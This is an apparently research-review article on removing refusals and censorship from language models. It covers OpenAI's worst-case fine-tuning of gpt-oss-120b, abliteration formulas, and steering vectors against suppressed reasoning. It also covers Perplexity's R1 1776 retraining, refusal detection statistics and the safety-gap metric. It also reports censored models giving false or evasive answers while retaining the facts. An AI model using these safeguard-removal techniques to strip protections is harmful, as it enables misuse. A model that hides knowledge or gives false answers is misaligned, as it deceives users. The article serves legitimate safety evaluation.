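Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make a nearly finished version of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

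The researchers first used a short round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its scores on benchmarks such as a graduate-level science exam. They then trained it further in biology, giving it a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text.

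Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The clearest case is a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to address that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Specialised training seems to have added little knowledge.

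In cybersecurity, the original model never refused the test exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level exercises slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model must chain many steps together, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The failures mostly involved managing time, using tools and following instructions. OpenAI had already trained the model heavily in these general skills, and more hacking practice did not fix the failures.

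The fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every internal test but one, where it was a point ahead. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 in biology. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

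This is reassuring only to the extent that OpenAI tried hard enough, and Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why it may not have. Their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and their tools were basic. They didn't try further pretraining on the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data, perhaps the most obvious way to teach the model what it lacked. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. OpenAI also wanted to release the model it was judging.

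The comparison with other open models has a different weakness because OpenAI did not fine-tune the competitors. It therefore probably underestimated them, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This errs on the side of caution. But if every developer asks only whether its model is much more capable than those already available, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous model without any single release seeming to matter. Wallace and colleagues raise this point and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their results apply to one model from mid-2025, and they note that even small open models could reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

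### Compared with removing a direction

Finding a refusal direction requires running the model on harmful and harmless requests, but it requires no example answers and no training. Fine-tuning requires example answers, which somebody has to write, collect or generate, and enough memory for training. Volkov tested both methods on Llama 3 and judged direction removal cheaper because it involves no training. Both left scores on general benchmarks almost unchanged. When fine-tuning a model of moderate size costs a few dollars, though, price is unlikely to determine which method people choose, and the need for example answers is the bigger obstacle.

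Abliteration is mathematically similar to fine-tuning with a low-rank add-on. It replaces a weight matrix W with W − r(rᵀW), where r is the refusal direction. This has the form W + BA, with B = −r and A = rᵀW, so it is a rank-one add-on whose entries come from a formula instead of from training. An add-on trained on the same matrices could in principle make the same change. It could also act on several directions at once, which may matter if refusal depends on more than one.

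That freedom makes it harder to control what changes. Abliteration has side effects, but they all come from removing one known direction, whereas a fine-tuned model can pick up anything the example answers have in common, including their length, tone and mistakes. The DeepSeek variant that stopped reasoning is an extreme example. Because the model learns from the examples, fine-tuning can also teach it facts and skills, if the examples are good enough and the training is extensive enough. Abliteration can't teach either, which seriously limits its use against political censorship, because a model may give the official account of an event without refusing anything.

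## Removing political censorship from Chinese models

A Chinese model may censor a political topic by refusing to answer, giving the official account, leaving out what the user asked about, or making a false claim with complete confidence. A method that only stops refusals can leave the other three behaviors in place, so political censorship is a harder test of decensoring than safety refusals are.

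### How the models censor

The largest body of evidence concerns DeepSeek-R1. Naseh and colleagues started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. They drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded every question that any of three other models flagged as harmful, then kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English.

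R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of these questions and openly refused the other 2.7%. When asked for the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for instance, it replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times and that reunification was certain.

A collection of only censored questions can't show how often R1 censors a subject, so Naseh and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each category. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90% in 86 of them. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign of the late 1950s. But R1 showed no sign of censorship when summarising or translating articles on the same kinds of subjects, so direct questions seem to trigger censorship more than the subject itself does.

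The language of the question also matters. R1 censored 99.6% of the 10,030 questions when they were translated into Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's training gave some languages more weight. Some decline was likely in any translation, because they had selected questions that R1 censored in English, and R1 might have answered some of those if they were merely reworded in English. Even so, the rate barely fell in Chinese.

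R1 is also an extreme case. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the same questions, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the questions.

Omissions are harder to count than stock answers. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from the same news archive, through DeepSeek's own online service. The service returned an error or a blank reply for 12 topics. For another 72 (11%), R1's reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's key words. Neither problem occurred with 20 topics unrelated to China.

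This rate is far below the one for the 10,030 questions. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's use of smaller models distilled from R1, but the high rates came from the full R1, and the distilled models in that study hardly censored anything. A more likely reason is that the two studies counted different things. An answer that names the topic and then recites the official position passes a key-word test.

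Qiu and colleagues also fed R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "fact" were often missing from R1's real answers, while "innovation" and "enhance", both common in the party newspaper *People's Daily*, appeared more often in its answers on broad themes. This comparison is weak because the words most often missing also included "review", "suggestion" and "improve", as one would expect if V3 had critiqued the reasoning as a draft.

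Other answers are false. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked Alibaba's Qwen3 how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions. It usually answered that the government had always protected and promoted them. It occasionally answered the same question truthfully, so it had learned the facts.

The slant may reach subjects that nobody would think to test. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, a review by the European research institute CEIAS, cites two findings, neither of which involves a refusal that could be removed. One study found party slogans in R1's answers about culture and tourism. The security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and that politically sensitive context, such as a mention of Tibet, raised the likelihood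 of severe flaws by up to 50%.

### Reasoning that stops as soon as it starts

R1 and the models distilled from it put their reasoning between two markers. On sensitive questions, they often write the closing marker immediately after the opening one, then refuse or give a stock answer. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) calls this thought suppression.

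In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) measured censorship in three distilled models built on Qwen2.5. They used 1,455 prompts on subjects the Chinese government was likely to object to, 513 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones.

| Model size | Type of prompt | Refused | Reasoning suppressed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Sensitive | 25.0% | 59.8% | 24.8% |
| 1.5B | Harmful | 6.6% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
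| 7B | Sensitive | 32.4% | 75.3% | 31.5% |
| 7B | Harmful | 23.0% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| 32B | Sensitive | 43.6% | 74.8% | 41.6% |
| 32B | Harmful | 25.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

All three models refused political questions more often than harmful ones. They rarely suppressed their reasoning on anything else, and did so on at most 3% of the harmless prompts. In the 32B model, about 95% of the refusals on sensitive prompts came with suppressed reasoning, but only about 56% of the responses with suppressed reasoning were refusals. Many of the others leaned towards the Chinese government's position.

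Rager and colleagues got a similar result from a 70B model distilled from R1 onto Llama. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and ordinary responses, 96% of the refusals had suppressed reasoning, and 60% of the responses with suppressed reasoning were refusals. The other 40% included short replies to harmless questions and longer answers that followed the party line.

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Naseh and colleagues, who sent their 10,030 questions to six distilled models, including the same three Qwen versions, and found censorship in at most 0.3% of the responses. Prompt formatting may explain the difference. DeepSeek has noted that its models sometimes skip their reasoning, and it recommends a format that makes them begin it. Cyberey and Evans used a format that let the model skip its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues adopted another of DeepSeek's recommended settings,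 and if they also used the recommended format, they may have unintentionally prevented most of the censorship.

### A steering vector for suppressed reasoning

The first token after the opening marker shows whether the model is about to reason or stop. Cyberey and Evans used this to give each prompt a score:

s = P(reasoning stops at once) − P(reasoning begins)

If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8. The researchers recorded the model's activations, h, at the end of each prompt. For the prompts with clearly positive scores, they computed a weighted average:

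v_stop = sum of s × (h − h₀) / sum of s

Here h₀ is the average activation for prompts with scores near zero, where the model could go either way. They computed a second average from the prompts with clearly negative scores, scaled both to length 1 and subtracted the second from the first. Arditi and colleagues had found the refusal direction by taking the unweighted difference between two averages. This version gives more weight to prompts where the model leans strongly one way, and nobody has to sort the prompts by hand.

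To steer the model, Cyberey and Evans removed each activation's component along this vector, measured from h₀, then added the vector back at a chosen strength. At a strength of zero, the 7B model was about equally likely to reason or stop. It became more likely to reason at negative strengths and to stop at positive ones.

Steering also changed some of the answers. With the vector at −1, the model listed reasons why the Tiananmen Square protests are taboo in China, including political suppression and government censorship. There is systematic evidence that steering controls whether the model reasons, but only examples like this one suggest that it improves the answers.

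### Does suppression cause the censorship?

If suppressed reasoning caused refusals, suppressing a model's reasoning on an ordinary request should make it refuse. Rager and colleagues tried this on their 70B model with 100 harmless requests that it normally answered. It refused three, including one about types of tea and their origins.

They also compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of the answer. The difference was about 3.4 times as large with suppressed reasoning, which they interpret as a hidden push towards refusal. That interpretation works only if "Sorry" already had the higher score, since otherwise the same ratio would mean that suppression made a refusal less likely.

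The experiment shows that suppression is rarely enough to make the model refuse something harmless. Naseh and colleagues separately tested what happens when a model starts reasoning about a question it would otherwise censor. When they induced the full R1 to reason, it gave full answers to 97.9% of the 10,030 questions. In 202 of the remaining 215 cases, it reasoned but still refused.

Both results would make sense if R1 had memorised its stock answers together with the empty reasoning that precedes them. Rager and colleagues also see suppression as a sign of memorised responses. A harmless question has no stock answer, so empty reasoning leads to an ordinary short reply. On a sensitive question, reasoning takes the model away from the text it memorised. This would explain why the vector found by Cyberey and Evans helps. However, starting the reasoning can't correct a slant within it, and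 R1 sometimes reasons about a topic and then leaves it out of the answer.

### Retraining R1

In early 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 fine-tuned to remove the censorship. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a summary in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a multilingual classifier to detect those topics and used it to select 40,000 prompts. It paired each prompt with a factual answer, including a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style, and trained the model on the pairs. This dataset is much larger than the ten examples that were enough to weaken safety refusals in Llama-2, and unlike those examples, it could teach the model new facts as well as get it to state facts it already knew.

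Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 prompts, with people and AI models as judges. The judges rated none of its responses as censored, compared with about 85% for the original R1, 73% for DeepSeek-V3, 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1% for o3-mini. Scores on four language and mathematics benchmarks barely changed. The largest drop was on a set of competition problems, from 80.96% to 79.8%.

eWeek reported an example of the kind of change Perplexity wanted. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 discussed the risks to Nvidia, such as Chinese export bans and cyberattacks.

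The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes the model's information as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", but the company's test measured only whether answers were evasive or overly sanitised. The measured rate of censorship also depends heavily on the questions and the definition of censorship. Perplexity's judges found that DeepSeek-V3 censored 73% of the time, while Naseh and colleagues put the figure at 13.4% on questions they had chosen because R1 censored them.

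Independent checks support the claim that the refusals are gone, with one important exception. Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and found no refusals or stock answers. Rager and colleagues examined a 70B version with a program that doesn't depend on a fixed list of questions. It gets a model to name sensitive subjects, tests whether the model refuses requests about each one, and uses the refused subjects to find more. On Tulu 3, whose safety training data is public, the program found about 83% of the subjects the developers had trained the model to refuse.

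R1 1776 with 16-bit weights answered questions on all the political subjects tested. When its weights were compressed to 8 bits, the model refused questions on ten groups of these subjects, including human rights and the political status of Taiwan and Tibet. The difference appeared in both English and Chinese. When asked in English to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version skipped its reasoning and apologised.

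This kind of compression, called quantisation, rounds every weight so that the model needs less memory. If retraining had moved many weights by less than one rounding step, the rounded model would be much closer to the original than Perplexity intended. Rager and colleagues don't establish that this was the cause, but the problem affected Perplexity's own service, which had been running the compressed version. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The clean result on the 10,030 questions appeared in May, so it may describe the service after the fix.

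### Recovering what a censored model knows

Perplexity's training answers contained facts about the censored topics, so a correct answer from R1 1776 could come from that training rather than from knowledge already in the original model. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by using methods that supply no information about the topics.

They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and Xi Jinping, and selected those on which Qwen3-32B was least accurate. They left out most questions it always refused, since they wanted cases where it sometimes lied and sometimes told the truth. They used 10 questions to tune the methods and 90 to test them. They compiled more than 1,500 correct facts by having GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, keeping the facts that appeared in at least three answers, and having Gemini 3 Flash check them.

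The researchers tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Three methods worked best. The first had the model continue a plain document instead of replying in a chat. The second placed 16 questions and truthful answers on other subjects before the sensitive question. The third fine-tuned the model on general examples of honesty unrelated to China.

Fine-tuning the smaller model produced the largest gain. Over ten attempts at each question, the original model gave 26% of the facts and the fine-tuned model gave 73%, counting only facts that the model stated correctly more often than it contradicted them. None of the fine-tuning data dealt with the sensitive subjects, so the additional facts must have come from earlier training. This is stronger evidence that censorship leaves knowledge intact than a low refusal rate could be.

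Earlier conversations about random subjects also made the answers more truthful, as did fine-tuning on an ordinary collection of instructions, so encouraging honesty may not explain most of the improvement. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best methods just impair the model's ability to hide information, which fits the finding that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety refusals. But fine-tuning on the same ordinary questions with answers written by DeepSeek made the model less honest, so the source of the training answers mattered.

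Abliteration was not among the best methods on this test, though the researchers expected that it would easily have come first if they had chosen questions the models always refuse. Removing the refusal direction does not in itself make a true answer more likely than a false one, and the main problem here was false answers, which no method eliminated.

The two simplest methods, which need no access to the weights, also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all started with honesty scores below 30 out of 100 and improved markedly. In a post summarising *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, the researchers report that three other Chinese models, GLM, MiMo and Kimi, had high initial scores, although Kimi still showed some signs of censorship.

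The Qwen models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's truthfulness almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

### Training a new model on a censored one's answers

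A company could also avoid the censored weights by using a Chinese model only as a teacher for another model. CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, tested whether the censorship would carry over to the student. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the results in July 2026. CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher and started the student from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

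CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. This separates reluctance about China from reluctance about sensitive subjects in general. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers. CTGT's own post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, reports that the teacher's answers on China were seven standard deviations away from what the comparison questions predicted, while the student behaved like its American base model. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the teacher said there was no evidence that they existed, and the student said there was evidence.

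The result is less surprising than it sounds because CTGT was training the student for financial reasoning, on data that contained no sensitive material about China. CTGT therefore tested only whether censorship can spread through unrelated text. It also used a single pair of models and didn't identify why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT sells distilled models to financial firms, some of which are wary of anything built on Chinese models. The company says the models it sells don't use Chinese ones, but it still has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is safe.

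Censorship does transfer when the training data contains even a few censored answers. Naseh and colleagues added R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a 7B Qwen model on the combined data. With 30 such answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other Chinese subjects and sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions. Training on ten refusals produced a censorship rate of 98.5%, compared with 82% for ten stock answers. Anyone who distils a Chinese model on general questions would therefore have to check the data for political ones.

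### Ending refusal and restoring accuracy

R1 1776 answered every question, so it succeeded completely by the usual measure. Naseh and colleagues also compared its answers to 600 of their questions with those of the original R1, which they had induced to reason. They used two OpenAI models to judge which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 picked the original R1's answer in 58% of cases, and o3 picked it in 62.5%.

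In one example, an answer from R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither, though he did sign the charter. Both errors exaggerate his role in the democracy movement. A single case can't establish a general slant, but a model trained on thousands of answers about Chinese repression could plausibly learn to dramatize it.

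These comparisons don't measure how accurate either answer is, because the judge only chooses between the two, and AI judges also make factual mistakes. In another test, GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answers as closer than R1 1776's to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high in about 70% of cases. This shows only that R1 1776's answers are further from those of one American model, though Naseh and colleagues treat it as evidence that R1 1776 may be more biased.

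Some questions have no agreed answer to measure a model against. As Cyberey and Evans steered their model away from thought suppression, its position on Taiwan changed. Without steering, it said there is only one China. At a strength of −0.5 it described the issue as complex, and at −1.5 it called Taiwan an independent nation. The method does not identify any of these as the uncensored view. The last is furthest from Beijing's position, but on a disputed question that is poor evidence of accuracy. An answer that sets out who claims what and how Taiwan is governed would be a better target than any single verdict.

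The main strength of the list used by Casademunt and colleagues is that it relies on checkable facts, which are an easier standard. But the list contains only what GPT-4.1-mini mentioned, so a model gets no credit for any other true fact. Western models also have leanings. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A Chinese model retrained to match their answers could therefore still lean towards Beijing when asked in Chinese.

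## Measuring what removal achieves and what it costs

Most studies of decensoring report how often the modified model still refuses. R1 1776 did well by that measure despite the doubts about its accuracy. Young cites a 2026 study by Ko in which abliteration removed refusals but left a bias about Taiwan that varied with the writing system. Refusal rates are also less certain than they look, because a person or a program has to decide which answers count as refusals.

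### Recognising a refusal

Searching each answer for stock phrases is the way to detect refusals that takes the least compute. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained at least one phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". Automated abliteration tools rely on similar lists because they have to score many candidate edits quickly.

Keyword matching makes mistakes in both directions. "I'm sorry to hear about your landlord", followed by useful advice, counts as a refusal. A polite change of subject or gibberish counts as compliance if it contains none of the listed phrases. Arditi and colleagues note that the method detects memorised refusals well but can't show whether an answer is coherent or harmful, so they also had Llama Guard 2, a judge model from Meta, classify every answer as safe or unsafe. These mistakes matter more when a tool uses the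 keyword count to choose among edits, because it may pick one that makes the model avoid the phrases without making it comply.

A judge model processes the answer as a whole, so it can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording. It can also be wrong, and the usual check is to compare its labels with people's. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two raters who both call nearly everything a refusal will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

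κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 answers refusals and give the same label to 90. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the answers. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

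The table gives the reported figures. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are open judge models.

| Labels compared | Source of the answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and people | SORRY-Bench | 0.37 |
| WildGuard and people | SORRY-Bench | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuned judge models and people | SORRY-Bench | about 0.81 |
| Keywords and WildGuard | 10 original models | 0.73 |
| Keywords and WildGuard | 42 abliterated models | 0.39 |
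| WildGuard and Qwen3Guard | 42 abliterated models | 0.82 |

The comparisons with people come from SORRY-Bench, a 2025 refusal benchmark by Xie, Qi and colleagues, which Young quotes. The other figures are from his own experiments, in which each model responded to 972 harmful requests.

Keyword matching agrees poorly with human labels, but Young also cites a study of six unmodified models in which refusal rates from keyword matching differed from a GPT-4 judge's by only 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points. Both results can be right, because opposite errors cancel out in the total. If a keyword list wrongly counts ten answers as refusals and misses ten real refusals, its total is correct even though it has mislabelled 20 answers.

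Abliteration makes refusal labels less reliable. Keyword matching and WildGuard gave the same label to about 92% of answers from the original models but only 72% of those from the abliterated models. When Young looked for the keywords in the first 100 tokens of each answer, the two methods produced almost the same average refusal rate, but their rates for individual models differed by an average of 7 points, in either direction.

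When applied to the full answer, keyword matching counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard. Young attributes the difference to warnings and disclaimers that appear late in long answers, which WildGuard treats as compliance. He also cites an unreviewed practitioner report of the opposite error, in which keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a judge model found more than 33. Because keyword matching can overcount or undercount refusals, no fixed correction would work in both cases.

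Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. For eight abliterated models that other people had released, keyword matching and WildGuard agreed on about 79% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.18. WildGuard labeled 6.4% of those answers as refusals, so chance would have produced about 74% agreement.

We still don't know whether the judge models are right about edited models. Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models' output, and Young collected no human labels. His two judges agreed with each other more closely than WildGuard had agreed with people in SORRY-Bench, so the judges may well share some mistakes, although the comparison is loose because the answers were different. For each pair of models an auditor compares, Young recommends having people label about 100 answers on which the automatic methods disagree and 50 on which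 they agree.

### Compliance and competence

Even a perfect refusal detector would show only that the model attempted an answer. In Young's larger models, a separate classifier judged 75.1% of the abliterated models' non-refusals harmful and the remaining quarter or so not harmful. A harmful label doesn't mean that the answer is correct. Across all 42 abliterated models, about two-thirds of the non-refusals reached the 512-token limit, so the judges often labelled unfinished answers.

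David and Gervais (2026), whose results Young summarises, measured compliance and performance separately. They applied single-vector projection, the basic form of abliteration, to language models meant for security work. Compliance with unsafe requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The gain may have been small because the original model rarely refused the security task, as with gpt-oss on OpenAI's hacking exercises, rather than because the edit damaged the model's skills. Either way, the result shows that a compliance rate is a poor guide to usefulness. In another 2026 study that Young cites, Carleo and colleagues likewise found that abliterated coding models complied with requests to insert vulnerabilities into software, but their size limited how often they succeeded.

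Marking answers to dangerous questions is difficult because it takes experts and an answer key that nobody should publish. In their 2025 work on the "jailbreak tax" (also summarised by Young), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using models aligned to refuse harmless topics, where anyone can check the answers. When they used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, accuracy fell by as much as 92%. If that loss is proportional, a model that had answered 90 of 100 questions correctly would answer only about 7 correctly.

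That figure is the worst case for jailbreaks and doesn't measure abliteration. Many jailbreaks surround the question with a story, a role or some other distraction, which could itself make the answer worse. A weight edit leaves the question unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the same loss, but a harmless topic with checkable answers would be a good test for weight edits too.

### Losses on general benchmarks

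Researchers usually check for wider damage by running the original and changed models on standard tests. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics, history and medicine. TruthfulQA contains questions that have a popular but false answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body.

The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, after abliteration. The first five rows give results for the largest model Arditi and colleagues tested from each family. The last row comes from an informal 2026 test that compared Qwen3.5-27B with a public abliterated version, which has about 216,000 downloads.

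| Model | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, public version | −0.66 | −5.75 or −6.87 |

The two TruthfulQA figures for Qwen3.5-27B use different scoring rules. The smaller drop is in how often the model gives its highest probability to the best answer, which fell from 329 of the test's 817 questions to 282. The larger drop is in the share of probability the model gives to all the true answers combined.

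The MMLU losses are close to noise. The edited Qwen3.5-27B lost 1.42 points in the humanities but gained 0.48 in a miscellaneous group of subjects. Arditi and colleagues also saw changes of at most 1.5 points on a test of mathematical word problems, where three of the five models improved. TruthfulQA scores fell every time, which would rarely happen by chance.

Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA scores fall because the questions are too close to subjects that models refuse. The benchmark has categories on misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which an edit aimed at refusals could easily affect. If this is the whole explanation, the losses should be concentrated in those categories.

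Alternatively, abliteration may make a model more agreeable and therefore more likely to accept a popular belief. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that the refusal direction affects how readily a model answers "No". Many of the true answers in TruthfulQA deny something, as with juice fasts, so a model less inclined to say no would score lower in every category where the popular answer is a false yes. Nobody appears to have tested this against the first explanation, though the breakdown by category would be easy to produce.

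The public edit may also have been poorly executed. Its maker describes it as a crude proof of concept, and it lost more on TruthfulQA than any model in the first five rows. Running a more careful edit on the same Qwen model would show how much of the loss comes from poor execution. But the careful edits lost points too, so poor execution can't be the whole explanation. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning away the safety training lowered TruthfulQA scores, so the effect isn't limited to removing a direction.

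Young's tests are broader, with five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming. The average change for his 42 abliterated models ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. On a single programming test, however, one edited OLMo 2 model scored 13.2 points lower.

Abliteration tools try to prevent such damage by limiting the KL divergence between the original and edited models, but they measure it only at the first token of answers to harmless requests. Young found almost no relationship between this first-token divergence and the change in benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.03, where −1 or 1 would be a perfect relationship). Divergence measured over whole answers correlated more strongly, at −0.48, with larger divergences tending to accompany larger losses. Like shallow alignment, the first-token measure focuses on the opening of an answer,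 so it captures little of the error that builds up later.

His most extreme case was Gemma 4 31B, which normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. When he corrected one abliteration method for this, the edited model's refusal rate on harmful requests was 19.9 points lower than under the uncorrected method. Its first-token divergence was still within the limit, but its average benchmark score fell 21.4 points below the original model's, and its score on one programming test fell by 53 points.

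### Changes on tasks without refusals

Removing refusals can also change a model in ways that have no obvious score, which makes them harder to notice than losses on benchmarks with right answers. Young describes the abliterated models' decisions in Fafuła's stock-prediction test as more optimistic. Someone using such a model for financial analysis would have no reason to suspect this from its refusal rate or MMLU score. A general weakening of negative answers could contribute to both this optimism and the TruthfulQA losses, but the tasks are very different and the connection is speculation.

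Fine-tuning can harm ordinary answers more than abliteration does. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama 3 models, using 100 harmless trivia questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Fine-tuned models' answers were typically rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', although the loss shrank in larger models. Abliterated models answered about as well as the originals.

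The loss occurred after fine-tuning on harmless examples as well as harmful ones, so learning to comply with dangerous requests did not cause it. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed in the same models, which should lower confidence in studies that found no damage from fine-tuning but relied mainly on multiple-choice exams. The trivia test is small, though, and the judge may have reacted to a change of style as much as to errors. Abliteration looked less harmless in reasoning models, which lost a good deal of accuracy after it.

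Some side effects are improvements. Safety-trained models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. On Young's 350 harmless prompts, refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 abliterated models. The exception was a Gemma 4 model in which the edit had also failed to reduce refusals of harmful requests.

### The safety gap

For someone assessing a model before release, willingness to answer and knowledge both matter, since neither causes much harm alone. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, combine them in an estimate of effective dangerous capability:

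effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous subjects × compliance with dangerous requests

The safety gap is the change in a model's effective dangerous capability when someone removes its safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80% on questions about dangerous subjects both before and after removal, while its compliance with dangerous requests rises from 5% to 90%. Its effective dangerous capability rises from 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, so the gap is 0.68. With an accuracy of 60% and the same compliance rates, the gap would be 0.54 − 0.03 = 0.51. The model with more knowledge has the larger gap even though its refusals were no weaker.

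Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge related to weapons without asking for help in making them. To measure compliance, the researchers had a language model write openly dangerous requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, and used an automatic judge to assess the answers.

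In tests of Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest, and removing safeguards barely affected it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but compliance reached as much as 95% after removal. The gap in dangerous capability between the original and modified models widened with size, mainly because the larger models knew more. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

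Multiple-choice guessing makes the smaller models look more dangerous than they are. A model that knows nothing will get about 25% of four-option questions right, so with full compliance its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25. Correcting for guessing lowers the smallest Llama model's score from 55% to 40% and the largest one's from 85% to 80%. The largest model's corrected score is therefore twice the smallest one's, and the gap would widen faster than it does under the published formula.

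Multiplying two averages can also mislead. Suppose a model knows half the subjects accurately and complies only with requests about the other half. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the model never answers a dangerous request correctly. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a proxy and may be too high if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than benign ones. A direct test would grade answers to real dangerous requests, but this would require an answer key that nobody should publish.

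A small gap between the intact and modified models can mean that the safeguards were weak to begin with. The original Llama 3.3 70B already complied with far more dangerous requests than the other Llama models, so removing its safeguards added less. Capability after removal is therefore more useful than the gap for judging an open-weight release. The gap mostly shows how much a test of the intact model would underestimate that capability.

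The evidence covers two model families from 2024 with ordinary safety training. The researchers lacked the hardware to abliterate the largest model, the 405-billion-parameter Llama, so its result comes from fine-tuning a compressed copy.

### When the question format prevents refusal

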